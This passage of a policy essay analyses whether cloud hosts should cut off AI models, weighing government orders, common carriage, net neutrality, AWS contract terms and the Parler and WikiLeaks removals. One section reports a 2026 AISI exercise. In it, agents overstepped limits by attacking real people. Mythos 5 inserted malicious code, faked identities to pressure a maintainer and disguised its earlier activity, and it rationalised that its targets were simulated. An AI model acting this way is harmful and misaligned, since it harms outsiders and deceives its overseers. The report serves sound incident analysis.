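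President Trump revoked Order 14110 when he returned to office in January 2025. His own 2021 order still provided a basis for the identity checks, but the Commerce Department does not appear to have completed the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal, based on a copy from March 2025.

A government rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 instead regulates the chips inside the data centres. Companies need a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to certain foreign customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry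 and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, says it wants to stop them from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments (BIS (2026)).

To comply with the new rule, data-centre operators will presumably have to find out who owns their larger customers, so the rule brings back some of the customer checks for a narrower group. It does not require operators to judge whether a model is safe, and it gives them no general duty to report large training runs.

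### When a host can do more than the developer

An order to the cloud provider adds little if the developer obeys. In June, an order to AWS might have taken the two models off Bedrock a few hours sooner, but Anthropic was going to ask for their removal anyway.

The case for a cloud cut-off would have been stronger if Anthropic had defied the order, because a court can punish a developer later, but the host could stop the model in the meantime. Such defiance is probably rare among large American developers, which have offices, staff and bank accounts that a court can reach. Defying an order also goes further than refusing a request. Even if Amodei did turn down the administration's request on 12 June, Anthropic complied once there was an order, and it accepts in principle that the government should be able to block unsafe models.

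A host may also help when nobody can reach the developer. Officials and people close to Anthropic disagree about whether something like this happened on 12 June. For big developers, a rule that someone must always be reachable by phone would be simpler than a cloud cut-off. But the rule would not help with a small company that has closed or a customer who gave a false name.

The case for relying on cloud providers is strongest when the developer has lost control of its model. If someone steals a model's weights and runs them on rented machines, the developer cannot shut down that copy, and the cloud provider may be the only one that can stop it quickly. The same is true when someone uses an open-weight model for an attack. The provider still has to know which account to close, so customer identification and cooperation with the police matter as much as the ability to turn off a machine.

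A US court may have no practical way to make a foreign developer obey, but it can compel an American host that rents machines to that developer. This advantage lasts only as long as the developer needs American machines.

None of this helps much when the host and the developer are the same company, as with Google and its Gemini models. Heim and colleagues worry that such companies, and hosts with large investments in a developer, would have reasons to collude on false reports. They suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and limits on the closest partnerships. The events of June count slightly against this worry, because Amazon told officials about the weakness in Fable 5 even though it was an investor in Anthropic.

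### An agent that attacked real people

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of what a loss of control might look like. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

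Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but said several had come close to causing it.

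In October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up on why this had happened. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's researchers repeated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic agrees that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope, in nine of its 43 runs.

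A cloud company watching the machines might have noticed part of this, because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged the Tor traffic on the morning of the 28th. Staff quickly found the malicious code and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Cloud companies do look for such signs. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes how its automated monitoring caught intruders who were using stolen logins to mine cryptocurrency on customers' machines in November 2025.

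But a host would have had trouble interpreting what it saw. Tor has lawful uses, odd traffic from a cybersecurity laboratory is hardly surprising, and the host would not have known what the agents were allowed to do. A company that hosted only the model, not the machines the agents worked on, would have seen even less unless it read the model's text. Even then it might have been unsure, because the model kept asserting that the people were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications like this could make monitoring harder.

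The incident is good evidence that an agent can act harmfully for days before its operator notices, at least when safeguards are off and the agent has open internet access. It is weaker evidence for a cut-off by the host, because AISI detected the problem itself and stopped it within an hour. An operator with no security team might have let the agent continue. In that case, a warning or a cut-off from the host could have mattered a great deal.

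### Privacy, false alarms and evasion

Customers may object that the scheme would make their cloud provider inform on them to the government. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the concern, noting that in 2022 the US government used foreign-intelligence powers to access at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They reply that providers could rely mostly on technical readings, watch only the few companies working at the frontier, and report to the government only on reasonable suspicion of a violation. They also hope for "confidential computing", in which special hardware lets a customer prove one fact about its work, such as whether it ran a safety test, without revealing the rest.

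This is a fairly good answer for training runs, where the readings may be enough. It is less convincing for misuse, which a host usually cannot recognise without seeing what people ask a model to do. Confidential computing could also make a cut-off harder to target, because it hides the customer's work from the host. Requiring developers to use it to prove which model they were running would help, but no one had fully tested such methods when the paper appeared.

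False alarms are a problem even for the simpler task of sorting jobs by type. In one experiment Heim and colleagues cite, software identified AI jobs across ten kinds of model with 95% accuracy. If a host used equally accurate software to check 1,000 large jobs, ten of which were unreported training runs, it would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 50 others. More than four in five of its alarms would be false. Real data centres are also more varied than the experiments. Heim and colleagues concede that a 5% error rate may be too high, and suggest that hosts ask customers to declare what they are doing and investigate doubtful cases before reporting them. A host may not have time to do this if an official wants a model off within 90 minutes.

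Customers could also try to evade the checks by disguising a training run or splitting it among several hosts so that each sees only a small part. Disguising a run wastes computing power, and the authors think the cost could deter developers who are already spending tens of millions of dollars. To counter splitting, they propose setting the reporting threshold just above the size of existing models. A new generation usually needs about ten times as much computing power as the last, so a developer would have to divide the work among more than ten hosts to stay below the threshold, and few hosts have that much capacity.

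That reply works much better for training than for running a finished model. Copies of a model can answer separate users without exchanging data, so someone who has the weights could spread copies over many small accounts with different hosts. The threshold would not catch these accounts. Closing one would leave the others running, and users who lost access could switch to another model.

Customers might also move to a country with looser rules. Heim and colleagues think that only international agreement can prevent this, and point to the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. Limiting access to advanced chips for countries that refuse to join could make them do so. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this could hurt the US chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners kept their lead in chipmaking.

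## The case for a duty to serve: common carriage and net neutrality

A safety cut-off would give cloud providers new grounds for refusing customers. Supporters of a duty to serve worry that a host will drop a lawful customer because the two compete or because an official has pressured the host. Their proposed remedy is the centuries-old doctrine of common carriage.

### From inns to telephones

Ramzanali traces such rules to the Roman Empire and notes that they applied widely in medieval Europe. Under English common law, an innkeeper with a vacant room could not turn away a well-behaved traveller who could pay. Ferrymen and carriers of goods had much the same duty to the public. A traveller who arrived at nightfall usually had nowhere else to go, and the innkeeper had invited the public in by opening an inn.

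The duty to serve requires a business to accept all customers and to treat them alike. Without the second requirement, a carrier could evade the first by quoting unwelcome customers a prohibitive price.

In the United States, the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 applied these ideas to railways. It required "reasonable and just" charges, made railways publish them, and banned discriminatory pricing of short and long journeys. The Hepburn Act of 1906 went further. Narechania and Sitaraman explain that it stopped railways from carrying goods for companies in which they had a stake, with one exception, so that they had no business of their own to favour. The Communications Act of 1934 extended the railway model to telephones.

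To decide whether a business is a common carrier, courts ask whether it offers its service to the public indiscriminately and whether customers choose what it carries. Being important is not enough on its own. In a leading 1976 case, *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. FCC*, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a company is not a common carrier if it decides case by case whether, and on what terms, to deal with customers. A carrier may specialise, for example by moving only furniture, as long as it serves everyone who has furniture to move.

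A common carrier can refuse service, but only for a reason it would apply to anyone in the same position. An inn may turn away guests when it is full, a railway may refuse badly packed explosives, and a telephone company may disconnect a customer who doesn't pay.

### How well the reasons fit rented computing power

The oldest reason for a duty to serve is that customers cannot do without the service. This reason applies well to the cloud. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Ramzanali, *Issues in Science and Technology*, early 2026) describes an AWS outage in October 2025 that took WhatsApp, Signal and Reddit offline and kept some people out of their bank accounts. AI developers depend on the cloud even more heavily.

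Another reason is that customers have little choice of supplier. Sitaraman and Narechania, in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, compare parts of the AI industry to public utilities, which are expensive to build and become cheaper to run as they grow, so a few large firms tend to win. A developer who loses one host can still try the others, unlike a farmer served by a single railway, but Ramzanali estimates that a full switch can mean weeks or months of rewriting software. Losing a host may therefore do serious damage even when another is willing to step in.

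The closest parallel between cloud providers and common carriers is probably the conflict of interest that worried Congress in 1906. Google rents machines to developers whose models compete with Gemini. Microsoft and Amazon also sell their own AI products and have invested in some of their customers. A host in this position could give a rival worse service, or be quicker to drop it when an official complains.

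Cloud hosting for frontier developers fits the legal test for common carriage much less well. Anyone with a payment card can open an ordinary cloud account and rent a machine at a posted price, which looks like common carriage. A frontier developer negotiates a private contract for a huge block of chips. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, made a similar distinction in its last set of internet rules. Those rules covered standardised services for households and small businesses but not the services that large businesses negotiate individually. A duty based on the ordinary test could therefore protect a student's cloud account but not Anthropic's, though Anthropic is a far more likely target of a government request.

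A duty to serve also cannot prevent some customers from having to wait when there are too few chips. Sitaraman and Narechania suggest requiring chip designers and manufacturers to treat customers equally at least until supply improves, but this does not settle who goes first. A host that wanted to please an official could use the shortage to hide a cut-off, by letting an unpopular developer's contract run out and saying it had promised the chips to someone else.

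A duty to serve can more easily accommodate security screening. Airlines screen their passengers and still carry the general public, and a host could do the same if it applied the same published checks to every customer. But the danger in AI often depends on what a customer does with the machines, and a host that inspects that use closely is no longer acting much like a carrier.

### A catalogue serves two groups

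A model catalogue such as Amazon's Bedrock has customers who buy access to models and developers who want their models listed. A duty to serve the customers is reasonable because the owner generally sells to them on standard terms, and it would be odd to let one law firm use Claude and refuse another for no stated reason.

A duty to list every developer's model fits common carriage much less well. Hosts choose the models in their catalogues, and customers may value that selection. Developers can often reach the public through rival catalogues or their own websites. A hosted model also produces new output from a prompt, whereas a telephone line delivers the caller's words unchanged.

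If the duty to serve all comers had also applied to developers, Anthropic would have found it harder to defend limiting Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. The company might have satisfied an equal-treatment rule by publishing its criteria and applying them to every applicant, but those it rejected would then have complained.

### Ten years of net neutrality

The recent American argument about common carriage has mostly concerned broadband. Net neutrality requires internet providers to treat all traffic alike and bars them from favouring whoever pays extra.

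The FCC tried to impose net neutrality rules in 2010 without treating broadband companies as common carriers. A federal appeals court rejected that approach in 2014, holding that only common carriers could be subject to such rules. The following year, the FCC's *Protecting and Promoting the Open Internet* (2015) reclassified broadband companies as common carriers and banned blocking, slowing and paid priority. In December 2017, during President Trump's first term, the agency voted to undo this, and it published the repeal in the official register as *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2018). In April 2024, under President Biden, it adopted *Safeguarding and Securing the Open Internet; Restoring Internet Freedom* (2024), which brought the main rules back.

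Broadband companies sued, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the rules that August. It struck them down on 2 January 2025. The ruling, *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), relied on two definitions in the Communications Act. A "telecommunications service" carries information the user chooses between points the user chooses, without changing it. An "information service" offers the ability to generate, store, process or retrieve information. Only a telecommunications service can make its provider a common carrier. The judges concluded that broadband companies offer an information service because they give customers the ability to acquire, store and use data.

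Courts had previously upheld both the 2015 rules and their repeal, because judges then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024. A future FCC therefore cannot restore net neutrality simply by reading the same words differently, at least while the Sixth Circuit's decision stands. The FCC followed that decision with a rule that took effect in August 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

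### Why the cloud would need a new law

If broadband counts as an information service, a cloud provider almost certainly does too, because its business is storing and processing data. A hosted language model is even less like a telephone line, because it generates the text it sends back.

Even the 2024 rules would have been little help. They covered the connection between customers and the internet, a definition that the FCC said excluded services sold to websites and applications. According to National Law Review, they did not cover web hosting or data storage either. The FCC therefore has no existing rule it could extend to protect an AI developer from its host.

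Ramzanali does not dismiss other possible routes, such as a competition lawsuit or a rule from another agency, but he observes that courts have become unfriendly to neutrality duties in competition cases in recent decades. The private contracts that large developers sign would be an obstacle to an old common-law claim. Congress would have to pass a statute to create a clear duty that covers those contracts.

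### What the two proposals would require

Narechania and Sitaraman propose principles under which cloud providers would serve all comers, treat the businesses that depend on them equally, and charge transparent, uniform, public prices. The same approach could apply to chipmakers, to stores of training data, and to models and their APIs.

They regard equal treatment as a second-best answer to hosts' conflicts of interest, after structural separation, which would forbid a company from owning both the cloud and the businesses that rely on it. A regulator can tell whether Amazon owns an AI model much more easily than whether Amazon gave a rival slower machines, and a customer may be afraid to complain about a company it cannot do without. The two policies can also work together, since a cloud company with no AI business of its own could still choose which customers to serve.

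The authors do not want hosts to serve people blindly. They suggest that licensing rules could require cloud providers to identify their customers. They also consider making hosts or developers liable for what customers do, which would push them to screen customers first. Such liability is in tension with a duty to serve, because a company that may have to pay for a customer's misdeeds has good reason to refuse anyone who looks risky.

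Ramzanali's proposal is more concrete because it includes a sample bill. The bill would forbid cloud providers to discriminate among "similarly situated users" in access, price or quality of service, and the ban would also apply to companies they own or invest in. Providers could not give volume discounts or free credits, charge customers for taking their data out, or favour their own affiliates when supplies run short. They would also have to publish their policies on refusing service.

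The Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could enforce the law. Customers could also sue and recover three times their losses. A court could order a host to keep serving a customer during the case if the customer faced immediate and irreparable harm. For a developer about to lose access to its servers, that order might matter more than the damages.

Ramzanali describes neutrality as including an obligation to serve everyone, but the bill's sample text only bans discrimination. A host that closed a service to all its users would not be discriminating among them. His explanation also limits the proposal to customers who seek "lawful and reasonable use", but the bill's neutrality section does not include those words. Courts would probably reach a similar result by holding that a criminal and a law-abiding customer are not similarly situated, but Congress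 could easily write the limit into the bill.

The larger gap is that the neutrality section may not cover model catalogues. It covers rented hardware and platforms on which customers run their own applications, but not finished software. A ready-made model reached through an API looks more like finished software, although a lawyer could argue that Bedrock is a platform because customers build applications on it. Another section would bar cloud companies from any line of business that makes AI models available to others. Read literally, it would force Amazon, Microsoft and Google to give up their catalogues within a year. The new owners would be protected as customers of the cloud, but they could apparently choose which models to sell.

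### Requests and orders under a duty to serve

The FCC's 2024 net neutrality rules help test whether a duty to serve can coexist with government cut-offs, because police and security agencies have a strong interest in broadband traffic. The rules barred providers from blocking lawful content, applications and services, except for reasonable technical management of the network, but did not protect unlawful material. Under a separate clause, the rules also did not override "any obligation or authorization" a provider might have to meet the needs of law enforcement, public safety or national security authorities, consistent with other law.

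Each time the FCC wrote neutrality rules, it kept this exception for the government. The same words appear in its original rules, as preserved in the Code of Federal Regulations' *No unreasonable discrimination* (2014), and in the version in force after the 2015 reform, the FCC's *Other laws and considerations* (2016).

A valid order clearly falls within that exception because it creates an obligation. A cloud law with the same wording would forbid a host to drop a lawful developer out of dislike or commercial rivalry, but the government could still stop a model by using powers that Congress had given it.

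It is less clear whether the clause covers a mere request. It protects an "authorization" as well as an obligation, and says the rules do not limit a provider's "ability" to help. On a narrow reading, some other law must specifically allow the provider to act. On a broad reading, a provider may do whatever the authorities need as long as no other law forbids it. The broad reading would let a host cut off a developer after a telephone call from a security official, which many supporters of neutrality want to prevent. Copying the FCC's clause into a cloud statute would therefore leave open the most important question, whether a provider may act on a request alone.

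Ramzanali's bill handles this point better. It provides that nothing in it limits "the application of any law". The host would therefore have to obey an export-control order, but a government request with no law behind it would not excuse discrimination. The host might still argue that a developer under government suspicion is not "similarly situated" to its other customers. The bill does not rule out that argument, though a court might well reject it if the only difference between two developers was an official's displeasure.

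| Reason for the cut-off | Under the FCC's 2024 wording, if it covered hosts | Under Ramzanali's bill, for rented computing |
|---|---|---|
| The host competes with a lawful customer or dislikes it | Forbidden | Forbidden if the host serves similar customers |
| An official makes a request with no legal force | Unclear, because of the word "authorization" | Probably forbidden, but the host could argue that the customer's situation is different |
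| A valid order binds the host | Allowed | Allowed |
| The customer is using the service to break the law | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| A developer asks the host to withdraw the developer's own model | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

The last row describes what AWS did in June 2026. A duty to serve would be unlikely to require a host to offer a model that its developer had withdrawn. The government also made its telephone request to Anthropic, so a neutrality rule for hosts would probably have changed nothing that day.

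A neutrality law could have mattered more in February, after Hegseth declared that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic. It would have given a host that was considering closing Anthropic's account a respectable reason to refuse, and the risk of triple damages if it closed the account anyway. The law would have reduced the pressure on the host but not removed it, because the Pentagon could still have chosen its own suppliers, and the host might have decided that its military contracts were worth more than the damages.

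Orders that cover only some users raise another difficulty. Suppose the government had sent the June order, which covered only foreign nationals, to a host. A strict duty to serve would have required the host to keep supplying Americans, perhaps without being able to identify them reliably. A simple ban on discrimination would have let it switch the model off for everyone. Neither result is very satisfactory, so a statute would need to say how far a host may go beyond an order's terms when it cannot tell which users the order covers.

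Ramzanali's bill also doesn't explicitly protect a host that obeys an order which a court later strikes down. The host could argue that it had no real choice, but the developer might still sue. A host could therefore face government penalties if it refuses an order and a claim for damages from its customer if it complies.

Common-carrier status can also increase the government's power. Telephone carriers need the FCC's authorisation to operate, and the FCC used this requirement to stop four Chinese state-owned companies from providing voice services. Because of the 2017 repeal, it could not do the same to their broadband businesses. One FCC commissioner complained in 2024 that China Telecom was still offering broadband and data-centre services in the United States years after losing its authorisation. The 2024 rules would have let the FCC stop the four companies' broadband services too.

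That power over who may run a network is separate from the duty to serve, which governs whom the network must accept. But a licensing system for the cloud, which Sitaraman and Narechania suggest, could weaken the protection the duty is supposed to give. A host that needed an agency's permission to stay in business would find it very hard to refuse the agency's informal requests.

### Would the duty discourage investment?

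Opponents of net neutrality have long argued that utility-style rules discourage companies from building. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2024) argued that the American internet had thrived without "1930s command and control regulation". Carr became the FCC's chairman the following year. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research group sceptical of regulation, told the Sixth Circuit that the 2024 rules would dampen investment. ICLE (2024) cited FCC figures showing that 91% of Americans had access to high-speed broadband as evidence that lighter regulation was working.

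The figure shows how far broadband had spread after the rules had changed several times, but not how far it would have spread under different rules. The FCC had also declined to set prices, usually the part of utility regulation that investors fear most.

Ramzanali replies that leaving the cloud alone could itself hold back innovation, because the largest hosts can decide which AI products succeed. This is plausible, but his essay doesn't estimate how neutrality rules would affect data centre construction. The stakes are high because, according to estimates he cites, investment in AI data centres and computing supported 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025.

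His bill's ban on discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount does look risky for investment. Hosts may use such discounts to win the long contracts that make a new data centre worth building. Ramzanali objects to these discounts because they lock customers in and hide the real price. Congress could leave this ban out and still stop hosts from dropping lawful developers, so the risk to investment is a stronger objection to the full package than to a basic duty to serve.

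### Would hosts have to serve dangerous customers?

A duty to serve would not require a host to help someone attack a hospital, because computer intrusion is a crime and the FCC's rules expressly allowed reasonable efforts to deal with unlawful activity. Ramzanali would also order the Commerce Department to finish its customer-identification rule within 90 days, but he would remove the requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models. Critics had called that requirement unworkable and unsupported by proven risks. Supporters of a safety cut-off would regret losing that requirement, since it would have given the government early warning of some large training runs.

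The harder cases involve a model that may be dangerous but is still lawful. Offering Fable 5 was still legal when Amazon's researchers found a way around its safeguards. Under a strict duty to serve, a host that shared Amazon's concern could warn the developer and the government, but it would have to keep the service running until it received an order to stop or the customer broke the law or a published rule.

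Requiring an order would delay a cutoff, though perhaps by less than expected. On 12 June, the binding letter came a little over four hours after the reported telephone request. That delay seems tolerable for a weakness in a model's safeguards. It could be far too long for an AI agent that was spreading between computers, but such an agent would almost certainly be breaking the law already, so the host could act at once, without waiting for an order.

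The duty would cause more trouble when the evidence is uncertain. A host that suspects an attack may hesitate to cut off a customer if a mistake could cost it three times the customer's losses. Congress could protect hosts that suspend a customer briefly and in good faith, but the protection would have to be narrow. Otherwise a host could cut off a customer because an official telephoned, then claim it had acted out of concern for safety.

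### Do hosts have a right to choose?

The constitutional objection is that a duty to serve may force a company to spread speech it does not want to be associated with. The main recent authority is *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2024. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large social media companies could remove or demote users' posts, and industry trade groups argued that these laws violated the First Amendment.

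The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly considered everything the laws covered. To guide those courts, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform that selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed is making its own expressive product, much as a newspaper editor does. A state may not override those choices just because it wants a different balance of views. The Court did not decide how the same principles would apply to services such as email or direct messages, where a company may do little or no editing.

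Renting out computing power seems very different from curating a feed. A host that leases chips to a developer does not arrange the developer's output for an audience, and few people would mistake Claude's answers for AWS's opinions. In 2017, two federal appeals judges found that the net neutrality rules were consistent with the First Amendment, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw. The rules applied only to companies that offered customers access to practically the whole internet, and in 2024 the FCC confirmed that a company openly selling an edited version would fall outside them.

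Cloud providers could try to claim the same exception by advertising themselves as selective about their customers. A statute could remove that exception for rented hardware, where a court would probably see the duty to serve as ordinary economic regulation. Hosts have a stronger argument against the duty when they want to refuse customers over what they publish, as Amazon did when it stopped hosting the social network Parler. But renting out a machine still involves much less editing than choosing the posts in a feed.

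A host has a stronger claim to constitutional protection when it offers a catalogue of models than when it rents out machines. It chooses which models to offer, and may reject one because its answers are hateful or unreliable. A court could compare this to a bookshop choosing its stock, or to a shop choosing which software tools to sell, where the choice expresses very little. The Supreme Court did not decide in *Moody* which comparison applies, so a law requiring hosts to list models they had rejected would face a much greater constitutional risk than a law requiring them to rent out machines on equal terms.

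## The case for leaving the decision to the provider

*Moody v. NetChoice* did not settle whether a host has a constitutional right to choose the models in its catalogue. Supporters of provider discretion think hosts should have that freedom whether or not the Constitution guarantees it, and that it should also cover the machines they rent out. A cloud provider would decide which developers and models to serve, subject to its contracts and ordinary law. If an official asked it to drop a model, it could consider the reasons and agree or refuse.

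### Contract, responsibility and speed

Part of the case is freedom of contract. A developer and a host can agree in advance when either may end the service, and a developer that fears a sudden cut-off can pay for a longer notice period or rent from a second host. This works best for large developers with good lawyers, since a small firm has to accept the host's standard terms or go elsewhere.

A host also has a fair claim to refuse work it thinks is harmful. It supplies the chips, power and network connection, and few people would want it to keep supplying them to someone attacking hospitals just because no regulator had asked it to stop. The claim is weaker when the host can't see what its customers are doing, as is usual with rented machines.

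Hosts can also act faster than most regulators. A regulator usually has to gather evidence, check its powers and hear the other side, while a host can suspend an account the same day on evidence that would not satisfy a court. This advantage is smaller when the government already has a suitable power, as the Commerce Department did on 12 June 2026.

Providers' freedom to refuse officials may matter as much as their freedom to help them. If hosts had been legally bound to follow officials' wishes, Microsoft, Google and Amazon could not have kept offering Claude to civilian customers in March 2026. Refusing was fairly easy in that case, though, because the Pentagon's formal notice was much narrower than Hegseth's statement.

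Officials also want information about users, and a company can decide much of what they can get before they ask. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, a body of technology companies, academics and civil-society groups concerned with privacy and free expression. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the group that AI companies may hold users' prompts, whole conversations and the conclusions their systems have drawn about a person. An AI agent connected to someone's email or browser may also have access to private messages, screenshots and passwords. But a government can get only the data the company has collected and kept, and can identify a user from it only if the company stores it in a way that links it to that user.

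GNI's policy lead, Shreya Tewari, described a newer kind of demand, in which the police start with a prompt and ask the company who typed it. US investigators did this in a child-safety case after a ChatGPT user had shared some prompts with an undercover FBI officer. Abdalla thought that request was suitably narrow but warned that governments could misuse the technique. A host that stores no prompts has nothing to hand over. AWS and Google now keep prompts for some of the strongest models, so they have more data that officials could demand and they could refuse to hand over.

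### What AWS's standard contract allows

AWS's customer agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026, gives the company broad freedom to stop serving a customer. AWS may end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. It may suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer's activity poses a security risk to anyone or could expose AWS or others to legal liability. It may also terminate the agreement immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities".

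Under that last clause, the contract allows AWS to drop a customer because an official asked, even if the customer has broken no rules. The request need not be in writing or come from an agency with any authority over AI. The clause does not require AWS to agree, but if AWS does, the customer loses its most obvious complaint, that AWS broke the contract.

AWS protects customers' data more firmly than their access to its services. It promises not to disclose a customer's content to a government unless the law or a binding order requires it, and to tell the customer about the demand when the law allows. An official therefore needs legal authority to read a developer's files, but may be able to get the developer's account closed just by asking.

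Customers also have little protection after a cut-off. AWS normally gives departing customers 30 days to retrieve their data, but it doesn't promise this to customers it drops at a government's request. Its agreement excludes liability for lost profits and service unavailability, and caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the service over the previous year. A start-up that lost its business because of a mistaken request might recover very little. Large developers negotiate their own contracts, which may well protect them better.

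### Parler and the right to drop a customer

AWS relied on an earlier version of these terms in January 2021, when it stopped hosting Parler, a social network that presented itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter and preferred to remove as few posts as possible. AWS said it had repeatedly complained to Parler about posts encouraging violence and received no adequate response. On 6 January, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Three days later, AWS told Parler that it posed "a very real risk to public safety" and that AWS would end its service the following night. Parler, which claimed 15 million accounts, then went offline.

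Parler sued on 11 January and asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington to order AWS to restore its service while the case continued. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused ten days later in *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services, Inc* (2021). Parler had accused AWS of conspiring with Twitter and treating Twitter more leniently than Parler, but it offered no evidence of an agreement, and AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service.

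Parler's other main argument was that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. Rothstein pointed to the next clause, which let AWS end the agreement immediately if AWS had grounds to suspend the customer. Parler had not denied breaking AWS's rules, and it admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. A third claim, that AWS had improperly interfered with Parler's business, failed for much the same reasons.

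Rothstein also considered the hardship to each side. Parler said it faced "extinction", but conceded that money could make up for much of the harm. AWS argued that having to host violent posts would hamper its efforts to keep its services from promoting violence. The judge found this convincing and rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS carry such material so soon after the riot.

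The decision strongly supports a host that drops a customer for breaking its rules. It is less useful to a host that drops a law-abiding developer to please an official, because Parler did not dispute the breach or complain of government pressure. Rothstein also ruled at an early stage and did not dismiss Parler's claims. AWS's current terms are slightly better for a customer like Parler. AWS could still suspend the service at once, but it could end the agreement for that breach only if the customer could not fix the problem or had not fixed it within 30 days.

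### WikiLeaks and the trouble with a free hand

The main objection to provider discretion is that officials have more reason to pressure a host if it is free to drop any customer. A railway that must carry every passenger can tell an official that the law does not let it turn one away. AWS cannot say that about its customers, and officials can see from its terms that it is free to drop them.

The best-known example is Amazon's removal of WikiLeaks in 2010. WikiLeaks had begun publishing a collection of more than 250,000 classified US diplomatic cables and moved its site to AWS after attackers tried to knock it offline. Staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee read about the move and called Amazon on 30 November. According to Talking Points Memo's *How Lieberman Got Amazon To Drop Wikileaks*, their questions included "Are there plans to take the site down?" Amazon told them the next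 morning that it had taken the site down.

Joe Lieberman, chairman of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, announced the news himself in a statement, *Amazon Severs Ties With Wikileaks*. He called on every other company hosting the site to drop it immediately. He also said he would ask Amazon and other providers what they would do to stop people from using their services to distribute stolen classified information.

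Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted its decision. In a statement reproduced in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), it said that WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service, which required customers to promise that they controlled the rights to their content and that the content would not injure anyone. Amazon said that WikiLeaks plainly did not own the cables and could not credibly have edited so many documents carefully enough to protect the people in them. It added that AWS hosted plenty of controversial material and did not object to doing so.

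WikiLeaks replied on Twitter that Amazon's explanation did not fit the public facts and accused the company of lying (*WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying*, 2010). Boing Boing pointed out that US government documents have no copyright under federal law, and found it odd that Amazon had noticed a rights problem just after a senator's office called. Reitman and Hofmann, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, thought it was impossible to know whether the call had caused Amazon's decision.

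Neither version helps the case for discretion much. If the call did cause the removal, politicians got a result they could not lawfully have ordered. *WikiLeaks and the PROTECT-IP Act* (Benkler, 2011) describes how officials can do this by suggesting in public that a site is illegal and dangerous, which leads companies worried about their image to cut it off. No court tests the accusation, because the Constitution restrains the officials but not the companies. Benkler adds that this method takes down the whole site, while a lawful order might have covered only particular documents.

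*Amazon's WikiLeaks Takedown* (2010), a blog post on a Harvard site, argues that if Amazon's explanation was true, the process was even worse. Lieberman at least had to answer to voters, while Amazon decided hard questions about ownership and harm by itself, using its own reading of its terms.

After one host refused to serve it, WikiLeaks was reportedly back online from Sweden within a day. But Zuckerman (2010), in *If Amazon Has Silenced WikiLeaks*, warned that switching hosts would become harder as a few large companies took over the market, because smaller hosts cost more and cope less well with attacks. A frontier AI developer, which needs thousands of chips, already has fewer hosts to choose from.

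### When pressure breaks the law

The First Amendment binds the government, not private companies, so a developer that suspects an official pressured its cloud provider generally has to bring its free-speech claim against the official. US courts have been deciding such claims for more than 60 years.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for book publishers, holding that a Rhode Island commission had used threats to suppress speech. Justice Sonia Sotomayor recounts the case in the Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered harmful to young people. Its notices mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions and said that cooperation would make a referral unnecessary. A police officer then visited to see what the distributor had done. The commission could not punish anyone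 itself and claimed it was only giving advice, but the distributor stopped selling the books to avoid a court case.

An official with no power over data centres could therefore coerce a cloud provider by credibly threatening to involve someone who had that power. The case also helps developers because the publishers were able to sue even though the commission had sent its threats to the distributor.

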